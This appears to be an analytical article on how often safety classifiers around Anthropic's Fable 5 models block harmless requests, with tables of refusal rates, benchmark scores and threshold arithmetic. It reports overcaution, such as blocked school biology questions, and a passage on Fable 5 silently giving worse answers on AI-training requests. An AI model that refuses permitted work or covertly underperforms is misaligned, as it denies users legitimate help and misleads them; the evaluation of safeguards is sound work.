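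Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but the 0.38% was measured under different rules and on a sample of whole conversations. They also built their own version of the older design, which is a fairer comparison.

| System | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for request and reply together | 0.038% | 0.009 |
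| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 0.005 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third, not seven eighths. The final system also refuses more than the two intermediate designs. Its main advantage over them is that it needs less computing power, about an eighth of what the version without a probe needs.

The last column is the closest to a miss rate, but it is imprecise. The final system's figure is based on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be higher than the older design's. The column's figures also depend on how skilled the hired attackers were, and they don't measure how many ordinary harmful requests get through.

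When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. A company that looked only at the overall refusal rate would think them equally cautious.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with separate classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned these safeguards to be "stricter than would be ideal" so that it could release the model quickly.

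In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Under the cost rule, a lower threshold is justified both by a more capable model, because a miss does more harm, and by the fallback, because a false positive does less harm than a refusal would.

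The safety margin depends on the model as well as the request. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the later Claude Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that area. Fable 5 could block a biology student's question that Opus 5 would answer.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the categories that its classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

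| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them | Block until access can be limited to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, security training | Allow, apart from some errors in the safety margin |

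Anthropic often blocks requests in the third row deliberately. It doesn't consider them very worrying, but blocking many of them reduces the number of high-risk requests that get through. This margin would be unnecessary if the classifier could perfectly separate the second row from the third, so its size roughly reflects how much Anthropic distrusts the classifier.

On June 12 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported getting it to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's tests had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so by the company's own account, the extra false positives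 prevented little harm that was specific to Fable 5.

### Almost all biology, but few sessions

Anthropic reported early data showing that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. This looks inconsistent with its statement in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

Both can be true if few sessions involve biology. The overall rate of blocking is an average across topics, weighted by how common each topic is:

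F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w_nF_n

where w is a topic's share of the traffic and F with the same number is the share of that topic that the classifiers block. If 3% of sessions involve biology and the classifiers interrupt all of them, that adds only three percentage points to the overall rate. The same safeguards block none of a novelist's sessions and all of a biology teacher's.

A small anonymous test shows the same effect with real questions. In June 2026, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* sent Fable 5 the first 15 MMLU questions in each of eight subjects.

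| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. But half of the questions came from the first four subjects, where they blocked 72%. If questions in those subjects made up 4% of traffic and nothing else were blocked, the overall rate would be about 3%, well within Anthropic's figure.

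Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards and not from the way the test was run. One blocked question was why natural selection might favour taller giraffes. The test is too small to support finer comparisons. seconds0 emphasises that the safeguards blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but the difference is four questions and could be chance.

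Measuring by session also affects Anthropic's figure. A session with one fallback counts the same as a session with fifty, so the figure doesn't show how much work was interrupted. It may also be low partly because the people most affected stopped asking. For example, a biologist whose first three questions went to Opus 4.8 would have little reason to open another session with Fable 5.

### Independent benchmark results

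Companies that test AI models also triggered the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Another testing company, Vals AI, reported that nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

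The clearest measurement comes from Vals AI's two scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback on, Fable 5 scored 93.18%. When Vals AI counted every refusal as wrong, the model scored 55.56% and dropped from second place to 94th.

If both scores come from the same run, the safeguards blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The lower bound is the difference between the scores, which is the share of questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The upper bound is the share left after the 55.6% that Fable 5 answered itself. The test also includes physics, so the rate for biology and chemistry questions was probably higher.

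With the fallback, a block on a difficult exam question did the user almost no harm, because Opus 4.8 usually knew the answer. But developers who connected their own software to the model had to switch the fallback on, or blocked requests were refused. In the anonymous test, each block appeared as an error message saying that the request seemed to break Anthropic's rules.

Opus 4.8 may be a poorer substitute on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those where Opus 4.8 took over. The tasks Opus 4.8 took over may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the fallback lowered performance.

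Fable 5 refused most biology requests, but counting refusals as failures lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Someone choosing a model from that index would not learn about the refusals.

Vals AI's finding on cybersecurity seems to conflict with the anonymous test, in which no computer security question was blocked. The most likely explanation is that the two used different types of question. MMLU questions cover concepts, which Anthropic intends to allow, while practical security tasks often fall into the categories it blocks.

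Individual complaints are weaker evidence than these tests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* says Fable's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and describes testing them with the question "What is protein?" People looking for absurd refusals will find some in almost any system, and they rarely post about the questions that went through. Such reports can show that a type of false positive exists, but not how common it is.

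Complaints can also understate the number of false positives. At first, Fable 5 gave worse answers to people who asked for help with training advanced language models, without telling them it was doing so. A user whose harmless request triggered this safeguard would have seen a poor answer and not known there was a false positive to report. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback after an outcry.

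### The August revision

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology would mostly go through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still fall back to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

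The new classifier may miss more dangerous requests, so an 85% cut in blocking doesn't prove that most of the blocking was unnecessary. Suppose, using invented figures, that the launch version flagged 95% of harmless biology requests and missed 0.1% of dangerous ones. Its d' would be about 1.4. An 85% cut would lower the false positive rate to about 14%. If Anthropic had achieved this only by raising the threshold, the miss rate would have risen to 35%. To keep the miss rate at 0.1%, the classifier would have needed a d' of about 4.2.

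Anthropic published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell where the new classifier falls between these extremes. The company says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research. That seems hard to reconcile with missing a third of such material, but "generally" could cover a miss rate of 1% or 10%, and the difference matters a great deal for biological weapons.

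Misses on live traffic are hard to count, but a developer can run the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful prompts and publish both results, as Sharma and colleagues did for attacks. The developer might withhold these results to avoid encouraging attackers, but without them readers can't weigh the 85% against any change in misses.

Other evidence suggests that much of the improvement was real. Anthropic changed the rules and the training data, and its earlier research had found that better descriptions of harmless content help a classifier tell harmful content from harmless. The blocked questions also suggest this. One about giraffes and natural selection shares only its subject, biology, with work on a pathogen, so a competent classifier should be able to let it through without missing anything dangerous.

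Anthropic defends launching with these false positives by arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority of users who never ask about biology. The revision came 59 days after the launch, which gives a rough idea of how long that delay would have been, although access was suspended for nearly three weeks of that period.

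The requests that still fall back can have the same wording as harmful ones, because someone planning an attack could ask some of the same questions as a legitimate researcher. Scientists who develop a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

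Fable 5.1 followed in September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic repeats the 85% figure but describes it as the drop in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August announcement had applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. If many of those fallbacks came from professional research, which the classifier still blocks, the overall drop must be smaller than the drop for elementary requests, and 85% cannot be correct for both.

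The new cybersecurity figure has a similar problem. Anthropic writes in one place that the safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and in another that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which include correct blocks as well as false ones. Part of the fall also comes from a policy change, because Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. That change lowers the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

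In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic writes that it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable, and that the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. A better classifier could achieve both. But the system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block", and Anthropic intends to block requests in the margin. Widening the margin could therefore reduce the number of false positives by reclassifying them as intended blocks, without letting any more requests through. The August announcement had explicitly counted harmless requests in the margin as false positives.

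The system card also reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, so most of the remaining over-flagging probably comes from the separate classifiers. Anthropic can adjust those classifiers without retraining the model.

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users, gives a better idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with Opus 4.8 finishing any task that the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted. Some of the gap could be chance, but a difference in ability can't explain it because the two versions differ only in their safeguards.

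Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on November 9, with the same division between them. On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic still warns that many biology and cybersecurity queries will go to Opus models, but doesn't give a rate. On a scientific programming test, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap of only 0.7 points. That test differs from the one used for 5.1, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards became more precise.

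To reduce false positives for professionals, Anthropic lets security teams and life scientists apply to verification programmes that give them access to Mythos or to looser safeguards on other models. An employer's name and a vetted application can distinguish a vaccine researcher from an impostor who asks the same question. This information can reduce false positives that retraining would not remove, at least for people in organisations that Anthropic is willing to approve. At release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States.
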